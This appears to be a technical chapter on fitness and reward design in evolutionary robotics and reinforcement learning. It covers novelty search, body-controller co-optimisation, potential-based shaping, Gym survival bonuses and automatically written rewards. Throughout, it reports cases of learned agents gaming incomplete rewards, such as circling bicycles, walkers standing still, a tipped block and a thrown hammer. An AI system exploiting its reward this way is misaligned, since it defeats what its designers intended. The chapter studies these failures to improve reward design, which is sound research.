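If a hand-built walker scores less than the tower that won, the tower is an exploit, and the fitness function needs another requirement. If the walker scores more than the tower, the search failed to find it. The population may have converged prematurely, in which case a fresh start or a more varied population may succeed. Alternatively, the score may be deceptive, meaning that creatures have to score lower before they can score higher, and fresh starts will tend to produce the same result.

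The causes can combine, as they did with the one-push swimmers, which scored well without sustained swimming and also left the search stuck.

In 1987, Goldberg called a problem deceptive if small pieces of genetic material that score well separately don't combine into the best solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a looser definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve it in a reasonable time. This definition attributes the failure to the score, but a failed run alone can't show whether the score, the mutations or the encoding caused it. Lehman and Stanley address this in their experiments by changing only the score.

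### A dead end close to the goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley simulated a robot in a two-dimensional maze. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions, and four indicated the direction of the goal. A neural network turned these readings into commands for steering and speed. NEAT, which Stanley co-invented, evolved the networks in populations of 250.

The fitness score was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal at the end of the test. A robot that reaches the goal gets the highest score, but both of the mazes that Lehman and Stanley designed have dead ends that point towards the goal. Suppose one robot gets stuck in a dead end 40 units from the goal, while another learns the first half of the correct route and finishes 120 units away. The second robot scores 80 points less, so selection is likely to discard it.

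Novelty search replaces the fitness score with a measure of how unusual a robot's behaviour is. The designer chooses how to describe behaviour, and this experiment used the robot's final position. The program compares that position with those of the current population and with an archive of earlier positions that were unusual when robots first reached them. A robot's novelty is the average squared distance to its nearest neighbours among these positions, and the experiment used the nearest 15.

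If novelty is calculated from only two neighbours, a robot that stops in a crowded dead end, 1 and 2 units from the nearest earlier positions, has a novelty of (1² + 2²) / 2 = 2.5. One that stops in an empty corridor, 20 and 24 units from its neighbours, has a novelty of (20² + 24²) / 2 = 488. The corridor robot gets more offspring even if it is further from the goal. As robots fill the corridor, novelty there drops and selection favours those that go beyond it. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to decide when to stop the search.

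Lehman and Stanley also ran NEAT with random scores to see how many runs would succeed without guidance. A run counted as a success if a robot finished within five units of the goal in 250,000 evaluations.

| Maze | Selection by distance to the goal | Random selection | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | not run | 5 of 100 |

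In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, about a third of the 56,334 needed with the fitness score. In the hard maze, novelty search's successful runs took an average of 35,109 evaluations. The paper reports three successes with the fitness score in the hard maze, but four in a later passage. Both figures are close to what random selection achieved.

The random runs show that the hard maze could occasionally be solved without guidance, and that measuring the distance to the goal added nothing. A lack of genetic variety does not fully explain the failures, because NEAT already reduces competition between different kinds of network. Networks with different structures can still drive the robot into the same dead end.

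The experiment doesn't show how common such mazes are, because its designers built the dead ends deliberately. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, report that novelty search also did better across a wide variety of randomly generated mazes.

The chapter adds evidence from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Some pictures came to resemble cars or butterflies, although their close ancestors did not. When researchers set finished pictures as targets for the same algorithm, it couldn't effectively evolve them again. This fits the idea that the steps towards a solution may not resemble it. But part of the difference between the users' success and the algorithm's failure would arise anyway, because reaching a recognisable picture of any kind is easier than reaching one chosen in advance.

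### What counts as different behaviour

The designer of a novelty search must decide which differences in behaviour matter, even though they don't have to define good behaviour. Final position was a helpful choice in the maze because the task was to reach a position. Lehman and Stanley regard their comparison as fair because the fitness score also used only the final position, but the choice still builds in some of the designer's knowledge. If the search had instead compared how often robots turned, it might have kept producing new patterns of turning near the start.

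Lehman and Stanley tested how much the description could change before the method failed, again in the hard maze. In one set of runs, the program recorded the robot's position up to 200 times per test, which gave a description of 400 numbers. Robots can differ in vastly more ways under this description, but performance didn't drop significantly. They suggest that NEAT helped, because it starts with small networks and so tries simple behaviours first.

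In another set of runs, the program laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. The search was slowest with a 16-square grid, averaging 117,107 evaluations, about three times the usual number. Across 24 grids, only four of 960 runs failed to find a solution within 500,000 evaluations.

The method did much worse when the description was the fitness score, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. A robot in a dead end 40 units from the goal then counts as the same as one on the correct route at the same distance. If robots fill the dead end first, the one on the correct route is no longer novel. Merging behaviours did little harm when the merged robots were close together, but much more when it hid a step towards the solution.

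Removing two of the maze's outer walls caused the clearest failure of novelty search. Robots could now leave the maze and finish anywhere in the empty space outside. A slightly different heading was enough to reach a new position, so a robot could earn high novelty without learning to get round a wall. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2 of 100, a difference that was not statistically significant.

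Novelty search can also keep rewarding useless differences after it has solved the maze, because every new stopping place counts as new behaviour. A faulty simulator would probably produce more of these differences, since a body flying apart behaves unlike almost any other. Lehman and Stanley propose counting novelty only in candidates that meet a minimum standard, which would exclude such bodies if the designer thought to ban them. They also note that novelty search does not tend to refine the solutions it finds, and suggest following it with fitness-based search or using both scores together.

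Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm, which lacked NEAT's protection for unusual networks and started from random network structures. According to Lehman and Stanley, searching for novelty alone again found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with fitness found more exact ones. Two other groups got useful results from using novelty to evolve networks that learn during their lifetimes. These findings make it unlikely that the original result depended on NEAT, but novelty search still needs a suitable description of behaviour.

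### Walkers that fall after a few steps

In the same paper, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a three-dimensional robot with two legs. Each leg had a knee and a hip that could swing in two directions. The controller's only two inputs indicated whether each foot was touching the ground, so it had no direct information about the robot's balance. Each test ended after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot fell.

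The fitness score was the square of the robot's distance from its starting point. A controller that throws the body forward scores more than one that takes a small, unsteady step and topples, although the step may be closer to walking. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* gives falling the farthest as an example of a deceptive local optimum, meaning a solution that no small change improves. Unlike Sims's creatures, this robot couldn't evolve to be taller and so fall farther, so a controller that kept walking would easily outscore any that fell.

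For novelty search, the behaviour description was the position of the robot's centre of mass at the end of each second. If the robot fell, the program repeated its last position for the remaining seconds. A new way of falling counted as novel, but only until robots had tried similar falls. After that, the easiest way for a robot to be different was to stay up longer.

| Result over 50 runs | Distance score | Novelty search |
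|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the best walker | 2.88 m | 4.04 m |
| Standard deviation | 1.04 m | 2.57 m |
| Longest distance | 6.8 m | 13.7 m |

Novelty search produced an oscillatory gait in 80% of runs. In more than 40% of the runs scored on distance, the final walker took fewer than four steps. Only three of the 50 distance-scored runs produced a walker that covered more than 4 metres, the average for novelty search.

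The difference in average distance was statistically significant, but it was much smaller than in the hard maze. Even the novelty-search walkers averaged only about 27 centimetres per second over a full test, and their results varied widely. Novelty search also used more information, because it recorded the robot's position at every second, while the fitness score used only the positions at the beginning and end. Lehman and Stanley argue that adding the intermediate positions to the fitness score would have favoured a particular style of walking. That is probably true, but the two methods still differed in their data as well as their goal.

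### Bodies that stop changing first

When bodies and controllers evolve together, a population can also settle on a body long before it finds a good way to move that body. Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2016), in *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures*, cite a run by another group in which the body at generation 125 already resembled the final one. The score was 5.07 at that point and rose to 11.15 by generation 1,386 through changes made mostly to the controller.

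To examine this, they evolved soft robots built from up to 343 small cubes. One network determined which cubes were present and which were muscles, and another determined when each muscle contracted. Each mutation changed only one of the two networks. The score was the distance travelled over 20 muscle cycles, after a settling phase meant to discourage falling.

In 30 runs of 5,000 generations, the final body appeared at generation 558 on average and the final controller at generation 2,926. Cheney and colleagues then stopped all body mutations at a chosen generation and let only the controllers continue to evolve. Stopping body mutations at generation 25 or later made no significant difference to the final score. Stopping controller mutations instead, at any point up to generation 100, significantly lowered it. Some of the body comparisons only narrowly missed significance, so later changes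 to the body may still have helped.

One proposed explanation for premature convergence in evolving bodies is that a body mutation changes the effect of every command from the controller. Suppose a robot has learned to swing its leg just hard enough to take a step, and a mutation makes the leg longer. The longer leg could support a faster gait, but the old command no longer moves it far enough and the robot stumbles. Selection discards the new body before the controller can adapt. A controller mutation, however, does not change how the body responds to each command.

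Two follow-up tests gave mixed support. Soft bodies might be so flexible that almost any shape can move, which would make further body changes unnecessary. Cheney and colleagues therefore added a penalty for using many muscles, which led to more specialised bodies. The final bodies still appeared much earlier than the final controllers, at generation 419 on average compared with generation 2,968.

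But the gap nearly disappeared when each muscle could use only one of two timings. The final changes then came at generations 665 and 795, an insignificant difference, possibly because there were far fewer controller settings to explore. Choosing between two muscle types is also much like choosing a material for part of the body, so this version hardly separated body from controller.

Mertan and Cheney (2024), in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, tested the explanation more directly by removing controller evolution. In one condition, bodies and neural-network controllers evolved together. In the other, only the bodies evolved, and a fixed controller switched all muscles between full expansion and full contraction. Bodies with the fixed controller scored higher in all four combinations of terrain and robot size. The neural networks should have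 been able to learn the same alternating movement, so the combined search had missed good bodies that were easy to find when the controller was fixed.

### Giving new designs time to improve

If selection discards new bodies too early, comparing them only with others that have had no more time to adapt may help. In *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*, Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) gave each robot a "morphological age", the number of generations since its body last changed. The program removes a robot only if another has both a higher score and a lower age.

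For example, a robot that travels 20 units and has an age of 40 might have a child whose new body travels only 12 units. Ordinary selection would discard the child, but under this rule it survives because it is younger than its parent. After 30 generations of controller mutations, the child might travel 22 units while the parent travels 21. The child then replaces the parent because it travels farther and is younger.

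The experiment ran each method 30 times, with robots of up to 125 cubes. In an "overtake", like the one described above, a new body performs worse than its parent's at first and later beats it.

| Method | Average distance (cubes) | Overtakes by new bodies per run |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| Protection for new bodies | 32.0 | 76.7 |
| Protection for new controllers | 22.0 | 1.3 |

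Runs that protected new controllers also kept more variety in the population and used two selection criteria, but the bodies they evolved didn't travel significantly further than those from unprotected runs. The benefit therefore came specifically from giving new bodies time, which supports the 2016 explanation.

The rule was harder to apply to robots of up to 1,000 cubes, because a robot could be protected after a mutation that changed only a few unimportant cubes. Cheney and colleagues got the best results when they reset the age only if more than 20% of the cubes changed. In harder trials, where neural networks with sensory feedback controlled the robots, the robots travelled 31.3 cubes with this threshold, 17.2 with protection for every new body and 13.9 without protection.

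Other methods protect entirely new candidates. In Gregory Hornby's age-layered population structure, published in 2006, a candidate's age counts from the random creation of its oldest ancestor. Candidates compete only within their own age layer and move up when they become too old for it. The program regularly refills the lowest layer with random candidates, so an early exploit can dominate the upper layers without eliminating the newcomers below. A later method, age-fitness Pareto optimisation, drops the layers and removes a candidate only if another is both younger and fitter.

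In separate work on virtual creatures in 2011, Lehman and Stanley combined novelty with local competition by rewarding creatures for unusual body shapes and for moving better than the creatures most similar to them in shape. A small, slow creature could survive if it was the fastest of the small ones. They reported a wider range of working bodies within a single run than with competition across the whole population. A tall creature that moved by falling over could also survive, but it would mainly displace other tall creatures.

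### A map of 1.3 million bodies

A designer normally can't know which good bodies a search has missed. Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, avoided this problem by using a design space small enough to search completely. Their two-dimensional robots fit into a three-by-three grid, where each cell is empty, soft, rigid or one of two kinds of muscle. For each of the 1,305,840 usable bodies, they evolved a controller for 300 generations and recorded the best score.

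They then evolved bodies and controllers together for 10,000 generations, running each of three methods 100 times. The methods were age-fitness Pareto optimisation, MAP-Elites (which keeps the best candidate of each kind) and protection for new bodies. When a run found a better controller for a body, they raised that body's score on the map. They called a body near-optimal if its score was in the top 30% of the range from worst to best.

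| Method | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs whose final body no single-cell change could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Age-fitness Pareto optimisation | 17 of 100 | 22 of 100 |
| MAP-Elites | 22 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Protection for new bodies | 13 of 100 | 43 of 100 |

Most runs of every method missed the near-optimal bodies, and many stopped at a body one cell away from a better one. The better body needed a different controller, so a single mutation to the body alone could still lower the score.

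In a further test, Mertan and Cheney evolved only bodies and scored each one from the map. This search used half the population and a tenth of the generations, but consistently found near-optimal bodies. Good bodies were therefore easy to find when the scores reflected what each body could do with a trained controller. During the combined runs, new bodies typically scored well below what they could achieve with a trained controller, and all three methods regularly discarded the more promising ones.

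Early selection among good bodies was also close to random. After a few generations of training, the ranking of the best bodies had almost no relation to their final ranking, because some learned quickly and others slowly. A body chosen early, more or less by luck, gets more controller training, and later bodies have to beat it using a controller made for a different body. Mertan and Cheney compare this to a first-mover advantage in business. They note that another group reported in 2025 that rigid robots also include fast and slow learners.

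The map may be missing some near-optimal bodies, so their count is uncertain. After the initial 300 generations, no body scored above 2.35, which is below the near-optimal threshold of 2.53, so all 308 near-optimal bodies got their scores from controllers that evolved later, in the combined runs. Bodies that those runs rarely visited may be just as good. The better neighbours were real, though, because the program had found controllers that achieved their scores.

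Protection for new bodies did worse here than in the 2017 experiment. Mertan and Cheney suggest this may be because they protected every body mutation, with no size threshold. That explanation isn't fully convincing, since changing even one cell affects a ninth of the grid, and the smaller robots in 2017 needed no threshold. The method did, however, find the best single solution of all 300 runs.

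An alternative is to train a controller thoroughly for each new body before scoring it. This takes more computation, and it may lose an advantage of evolving body and controller together. For the five best bodies on the map, Mertan and Cheney kept the body fixed and trained new controllers from scratch, trying to match the evolved ones. For two of the five, they estimated the chance of matching the original score at less than 1%. Earlier bodies may have helped the evolved controllers get past a local optimum. The evidence is preliminary, because it took 300 runs to find the original controllers and each fixed body got only ten.

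Training each body first also does not fix an incomplete fitness score, which is why leaning towers still evolved in Strgar and colleagues' experiments.

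## Partial rewards in reinforcement learning of movement

An evolved walker usually gets one score at the end of its test. In reinforcement learning, the walker gets a reward at every time step, and a learning algorithm adjusts a single controller, called the policy, to collect more reward. The designer still chooses what to reward and can leave out the same parts of the intended behaviour. Learned policies have steered a bicycle in circles instead of to a goal, and have made walkers stand still instead of walking or move forward on their backs.

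### Return and discounting

One test run is an episode. At each step, the policy receives the state of the body, such as its joint angles and speeds, and chooses an action, such as a set of motor forces. It then receives a reward r. Training aims to increase the return, which is the weighted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, all rewards count equally. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an episode has no fixed end.

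Most reinforcement learning algorithms try to improve the return from every state the policy visits, not only from the starting state. A robot that has fallen over can therefore still learn to collect reward while lying on the ground.

Discounting favours early reward, the reverse of the late weighting that Sims used for his swimmers. The faller described earlier covers 2.5 metres in the first 2 seconds of a ten-second test, while the shuffler moves at a steady 0.15 metres per second. If the reward is speed without discounting, the faller gets 2.5 and the shuffler 1.5, a ratio of 1.67. If the weights decay as exp(−t/3), with t in seconds, the faller gets about 1.82 and the shuffler 0.43, a ratio of 4.2.

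Under this discounting, a longer test barely helps the shuffler, because its return cannot exceed 0.45 however long it shuffles. A shuffler that never stops would win only if the 3 in the exponent rose to about 15.6, which is a γ of about 0.997 with steps of 0.05 seconds. A γ of 0.99 is only slightly lower but leaves the faller ahead.

Reinforcement learning usually trains a fixed body, so a policy that learns to run will eventually earn much more than one that falls. Discounting makes falling more attractive early in training, when the policy can otherwise only shuffle slowly.

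### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away.

An agent learning to balance a bicycle needed only a penalty for falling. The Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes how the agent received the bicycle's lean, the lean's first and second derivatives, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Forty agents fell an average of about 500 times each before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

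A penalty for falling gives no information about where to ride, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards the goal, but they did not penalise driving away from it. The agent then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to the passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

Suppose the reward is one point for every metre gained towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. A bicycle riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres gets 60 metres closer to the goal in one half of each lap and moves 60 metres away in the other half. It therefore earns 60 points per lap for riding about 188 metres. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, and the circling bicycle passes that total on its seventeenth lap.

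But circling earns only about a third as much per metre ridden as heading straight for the goal. With discounting and no extra reward for arriving, circling is better only if a reward 1 kilometre of riding away keeps more than about 68% of its weight. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that riding a bicycle in circles of a certain radius is physically very stable. The agent may therefore have settled on circles partly because they were easy to ride. If so, the reward and the search both contributed to the failure.

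Their paper reports that an agent did eventually learn to ride to the goal. About 20 years later, other researchers used stronger learning algorithms to train agents to do this without any extra reward to guide them.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewards added to guide learning are called shaping rewards. They help with the bootstrap problem, in which an agent never finds its first reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified which shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

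The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, this is the change in potential. On a closed path, the agent ends in the state where it began, so the gains and losses cancel. If potential is minus the distance to the goal, the bicycle gains 60 points on one side of the circle and loses 60 on the other.

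Klassen illustrates the difference with a row of four positions leading to a goal. Each move between positions loses 1 point, and the final move into the goal earns 100. The first remedy, which is faulty, adds 3 points for every move between positions towards the goal. The second also adds 3 points for these moves but subtracts 3 for every move back, which is the effect of assigning the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. The table compares going straight to the goal with first moving one step forward and back, once or ten times.

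| Route from the first position | Original reward | 3-point bonus for moving forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One detour, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Ten detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the one-sided bonus, every detour adds a point, so the agent scores highest by never reaching the goal. The potential-based bonus adds 9 points to every route, so the routes' ranking doesn't change.

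With discounting, circling can earn some shaping reward, but no more in total than any other behaviour. After n steps, all the intermediate potentials have cancelled, and the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so every policy that starts in s₀ receives the same total, −Φ(s₀). For example, a bicycle that stands still 100 metres from the goal, with γ = 0.99, receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 at every step, and the discounted sum of these rewards approaches 100. A bicycle that rides to the goal, where the potential is 0, also receives a total shaping reward of 100, plus whatever the original reward gives for arriving.

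The same calculation applies from every state, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some task, so a designer would need to know more about how the task works to rule this out. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* say that Porteus had published the forward direction in 1975, and that Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

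### What the theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is incomplete. If falling over earns the most reward originally, it remains the best policy after shaping. In Doncieux and Mouret's terms, potential-based shaping is a process helper rather than a goal refiner.

The theorem also covers only the best policy, which training may not find. An agent trained with shaping can still get stuck in a dead end, and a badly chosen potential can lead it there. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if the potential equals the best return obtainable from each state, but anyone who knew those values would already have nearly solved the task. For a simple grid world, the designers estimated these values from the distance to the goal and the chance that a move goes in the intended direction.

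A less obvious gap appears when an episode stops at a time limit, because the agent keeps the potential it has at that moment and the cancellation is incomplete. If the potential is the distance travelled, there is no discounting, and the episode ends after 10 seconds, the faller keeps 2.5 and the shuffler keeps 1.5, just as if the designer had rewarded speed. This problem doesn't arise under the undiscounted theorem's assumption that every episode eventually enters a final state with zero potential. A designer can get the same effect by subtracting the remaining potential when time runs out, but then the shaping reward adds up to the same amount for both robots.

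The difference between rewarding a condition and rewarding an improvement also matters for posture. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two forms for locomotion. It describes the direct form as giving the current value of Φ as the reward at each step, and the potential-based form as rewarding an improvement in Φ. A robot that receives a direct reward for being upright can collect it indefinitely by standing still. With an undiscounted potential-based reward, it is rewarded for getting up but receives nothing more for staying upright.

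### Walkers that stand still for the survival bonus

Several standard walking tasks in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, use a direct reward of this kind. The tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The hopper, the two-legged walker, the ant and the humanoid all receive a fixed bonus at each step until they fall. The humanoid's bonus is 5 points, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points minus a small penalty for the forces it uses.

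Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found that the bonus led their method to policies that did this. The method perturbs all the policy's weights in a random direction, runs one episode with the change added and another with it subtracted, and moves the weights towards the better result. It is a simplified form of evolution strategies, so this case shows a weakness in the reward more than in the usual reinforcement learning algorithms.

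Standing still can earn more reward than early attempts at walking, because learning to walk involves falling. A humanoid that falls at step 100 loses the bonus for the remaining 900 steps, or 4,500 points, and an early attempt at walking covers far too little distance to make up for the loss. A penalty for falling has a similar effect. The locomotion tasks in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) penalised falls and excessive control, and the paper lists staying at the origin and diving forward slowly as apparent local optima early in training.

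Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training but kept it during evaluation so that their results remained comparable with other people's. The repair worked, as their best humanoid policies averaged over 11,500 points, of which the bonus can account for at most 5,000.

Mania and colleagues also objected to the thresholds that earlier papers had used to define success on the humanoid task. One paper had used 2,500 points, which a humanoid can earn by standing still for half the episode. Another had used 5,280. A humanoid that stands until the end and then falls forward earns somewhat more than 5,000, so reaching even the higher threshold is weak evidence that it can walk. Mania and colleagues set their own threshold at 6,000.

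Removing the bonus did not make all the gaits normal. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training from 100 random starts, some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. These gaits, which the researchers treat as local optima, appeared in the runs that learned more slowly. The reward did not specify how the humanoid should use its legs, so it included no direct penalty for such gaits. A faster gait would score higher, but only if the search found it.

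### The cheetah on its back

The half-cheetah is a flat robot with a torso, a head and two legs, and it can only move forwards or backwards. It has six motors, at the thighs, shins and feet. In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022), its reward at each step is

r = v − 0.1‖a‖²,

where v is the forward speed and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands. The official documentation, Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, gives the same structure: a reward for forward movement minus a control cost. Neither part measures which way up the cheetah is.

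Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, shows a video of a simulated cheetah that learned to move forward while lying on its back. He offers a "best guess" at how this happened. Random movements taught the policy that falling forward earned more reward than standing still. It then discovered that one strong push turned the fall into a backflip, which earned a little more. Once the cheetah was landing on its back every time, learning to push itself along from there was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

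This account is speculative, but it is consistent with how most reinforcement learning algorithms work, which is to improve the policy at every state it visits. A cheetah that always ends up on its back gets plenty of practice in that position and very little on its feet. An evolved creature that fell in Sims's test could lie still afterwards, because the fall had already raised its single score.

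Irpan classes this as a poor local optimum, which he thinks is much more common than reward hacking, a term he reserves for solutions that earn more than the intended one. Later results support his classification. The cheetah analysed in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) ran stably and earned an average return of about 9,668, which implies an average speed of about 10 metres per second if each episode lasted the usual 1,000 steps. Irpan gives no return for the cheetah on its back, but it would have to slide extremely fast to match that. The reward probably favoured running, and training failed to find that policy.

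Even so, the reward contributed, because sliding earned reward at every step. Other versions of the task also produce strange gaits. According to *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), the cheetah in the Brax simulator pushed itself along with its back knee instead of running on its feet. The paper's own version of the task made the problem worse by running more simulation steps per action, which was meant to let the cheetah cover a reasonable distance with fewer decisions. This suggests that the gait depends partly on the simulator and on how often the policy can react, as well as on the reward.

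### Ending an episode when the robot falls

Ending the episode when a robot falls is a simple way to stop it from learning to move on its back. In the Gym tasks described in *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020), a fall ends the episode for the hopper, the two-legged walker and the humanoid, but not for the half-cheetah, which can therefore keep earning reward while upside down.

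Early termination removes only the reward a robot could have earned after falling. It does not discourage a single dive, because a robot that dives and then lies still would have earned nothing more anyway. To discourage the dive, the designer has to add a penalty for falling or a bonus for staying upright, but a large bonus encourages standing still.

The table shows this trade-off for a ten-second test without discounting. Each robot earns 1 point per metre, plus a bonus for every second before it falls. The diver covers 2.5 metres and falls after 2 seconds. The beginner tries to walk, covers 0.5 metres and also falls after 2 seconds.

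| Bonus per second | Diver | Shuffler | Robot that stands still | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

The shuffler outscores the diver once the bonus exceeds 0.125 points per second, but standing still already outscores the beginner's attempt above 0.0625. In this example, any bonus large enough to prevent diving also discourages the first attempts at walking. A policy that already shuffles would not score higher by stopping, so the order in which training discovers these behaviours matters.

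Early termination can also backfire if most rewards are negative. Irpan recounts a second-hand story about a colleague's attempt to train an agent to navigate a room. The episode ended if the agent left the permitted area, with no penalty for leaving. Negative rewards were common and positive ones hard to reach. A total of zero was better than a negative one, so the policy learned to leave as quickly as possible.

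*DeepMimic*, a 2018 system by Peng and colleagues, trained simulated characters to imitate recorded movements. It combined early termination with varied starting poses, beginning each episode at a random moment in the recording. A character learning a backflip started some episodes in mid-air, so it could practise the landing before it had learned to take off. The reward measured how closely the character followed the recording, so a forward fall during a walk would have earned little.

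Varied starts and early termination deal with falls differently from Sims's settling phase, which removes a passive tower's height before measurement begins so that the tower can't use it. Varied starts don't remove the energy stored in that height, and a character that starts in mid-air has even more, but they prevent the policy from depending on one starting pose. Early termination acts only after the fall, so it also covers robots that tip themselves over.

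A robot whose episodes always end when it falls never learns to get up. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) relaxed this rule for a simulated ant, ending the episode only after the ant had been upside down, with its torso turned more than 2.7 radians (about 155 degrees), for a full second. The reward counted only forward progress, and the bonus for staying healthy and the penalties for control and contact were set to zero. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead treats a half-cheetah's state as irreversible once it has turned more than 120 degrees. The cheetah stays on its back until the agent requests a reset, which puts it upright.

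Qiu and colleagues ranked the same bodies under different rules and found that the choice of rule can make a large difference. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the design of learning environments more generally. They examined choices such as the distribution of starting states and the structure of the reward, and argued that these contribute to the brittleness of many reinforcement learning results.

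### Terms that rule out particular movements

Designers can also add terms for posture and effort to the reward. The hopper's reward in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* has separate terms for forward speed, height and angle, and a control penalty like the cheetah's. *Habitats* (2026), a system that generates objectives and reward programs automatically, used a different combination to make a half-cheetah crawl. The table lists what each term discourages.

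| Reward term | Robot | Behaviour it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | Hopper and crawling cheetah | Standing still |
| Penalty for a low body | Hopper | Collapsing or crawling |
| Body angle | Hopper | Probably leaning too far or tipping over |
| Control cost | Hopper | Needlessly strong motor commands |
| Steep penalty for raising the torso above a limit | Crawling cheetah | Running upright |
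| Penalty for tilting the body | Crawling cheetah | Tumbling or flipping over |

The two robots need opposite height terms because sliding along the ground is a failure for the hopper but the intended behaviour for the crawling cheetah.

The control cost doesn't reliably prevent the kind of shaking that balanced the poles on the cart. A motor command that alternates between +1 and −1 has a square of 1 at every step, the same as a steady command of +1. A penalty on the squared change between commands would be 4 per step for the alternating command and 0 for the steady one. Rewards for physical legged robots often include such a penalty, partly because rapid changes in command can wear out the motors.

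Setting a target speed is another way to limit exploits. In one of the tasks in *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization*, the reward favours a speed of 1 metre per second and a pose close to standing. A robot that reaches 3 metres per second by diving misses the target speed by as much as one moving backwards at 1 metre per second, and its pose lowers the reward further.

But every added term is also a partial measure. Irpan describes 2017 work by Popov and colleagues in which a robot arm had to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one. The reward for lifting depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. In one failure, the policy tipped the block over instead of picking it up. Tipping a cube onto its side raises the centre of that face by half the cube's width, and turning it upside down raises it by the full width. Krčah's jumping score had the same flaw,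 because it tracked the height of a part that started at the bottom but didn't have to stay there.

A reward given only for a completed stack would rule out this exploit but bring back the bootstrap problem. Popov and colleagues instead got the stacking to work with a reward that had many terms and coefficients.

Changing the reward doesn't always work so well. Irpan also heard a researcher describe training a simulated hand to hammer in a nail. The first reward depended on how far the nail went in, and the robot punched the nail with its limbs. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the robot then picked it up and threw it at the nail.

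### Reward functions written automatically

Writing and adjusting these terms takes a lot of work, so researchers have begun to automate it. The cheetah's crawl in *Habitats* is one of the automatically generated objectives. Another required the same cheetah to jump as high as possible while staying upright and not moving horizontally. The resulting policy hopped repeatedly with almost no horizontal drift.

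The jumping objective requires the body to remain upright and stay in place, which Krčah's scores did not. A somersault fails the first requirement, and a sideways fall fails the second. *Habitats* describes the resulting movements as well as their rewards, which matters because an exploit could earn a high reward. But two successful examples don't show how often a generated reward produces the behaviour in its description.

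That check matters more when reward programs are written automatically, because possibly no one has thought through each term. A system that writes a thousand reward programs needs a way to compare each policy with the stated objective, and a second automatic score would have its own gaps. Watching a sample of the policies would be slower, but it could reveal behaviour that neither score measures.

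*RoboMoRe* (2025) gives the automatic designer more freedom by using a language model to design a robot's body and its reward together. For the half-cheetah, the prompt gives the goal of running forward as fast as possible, and the model returns 24 numbers that set the positions and sizes of the body parts. The prompt also specifies the signs of some coordinates, for example so that the back thigh and shin extend downwards. These limits keep the body recognisable as a cheetah. But once the body can change, a design can travel farther because of its shape as well as its gait, and a reward that was adequate for one fixed cheetah may not be for a taller one.

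## Evolution and reinforcement learning given the same reward

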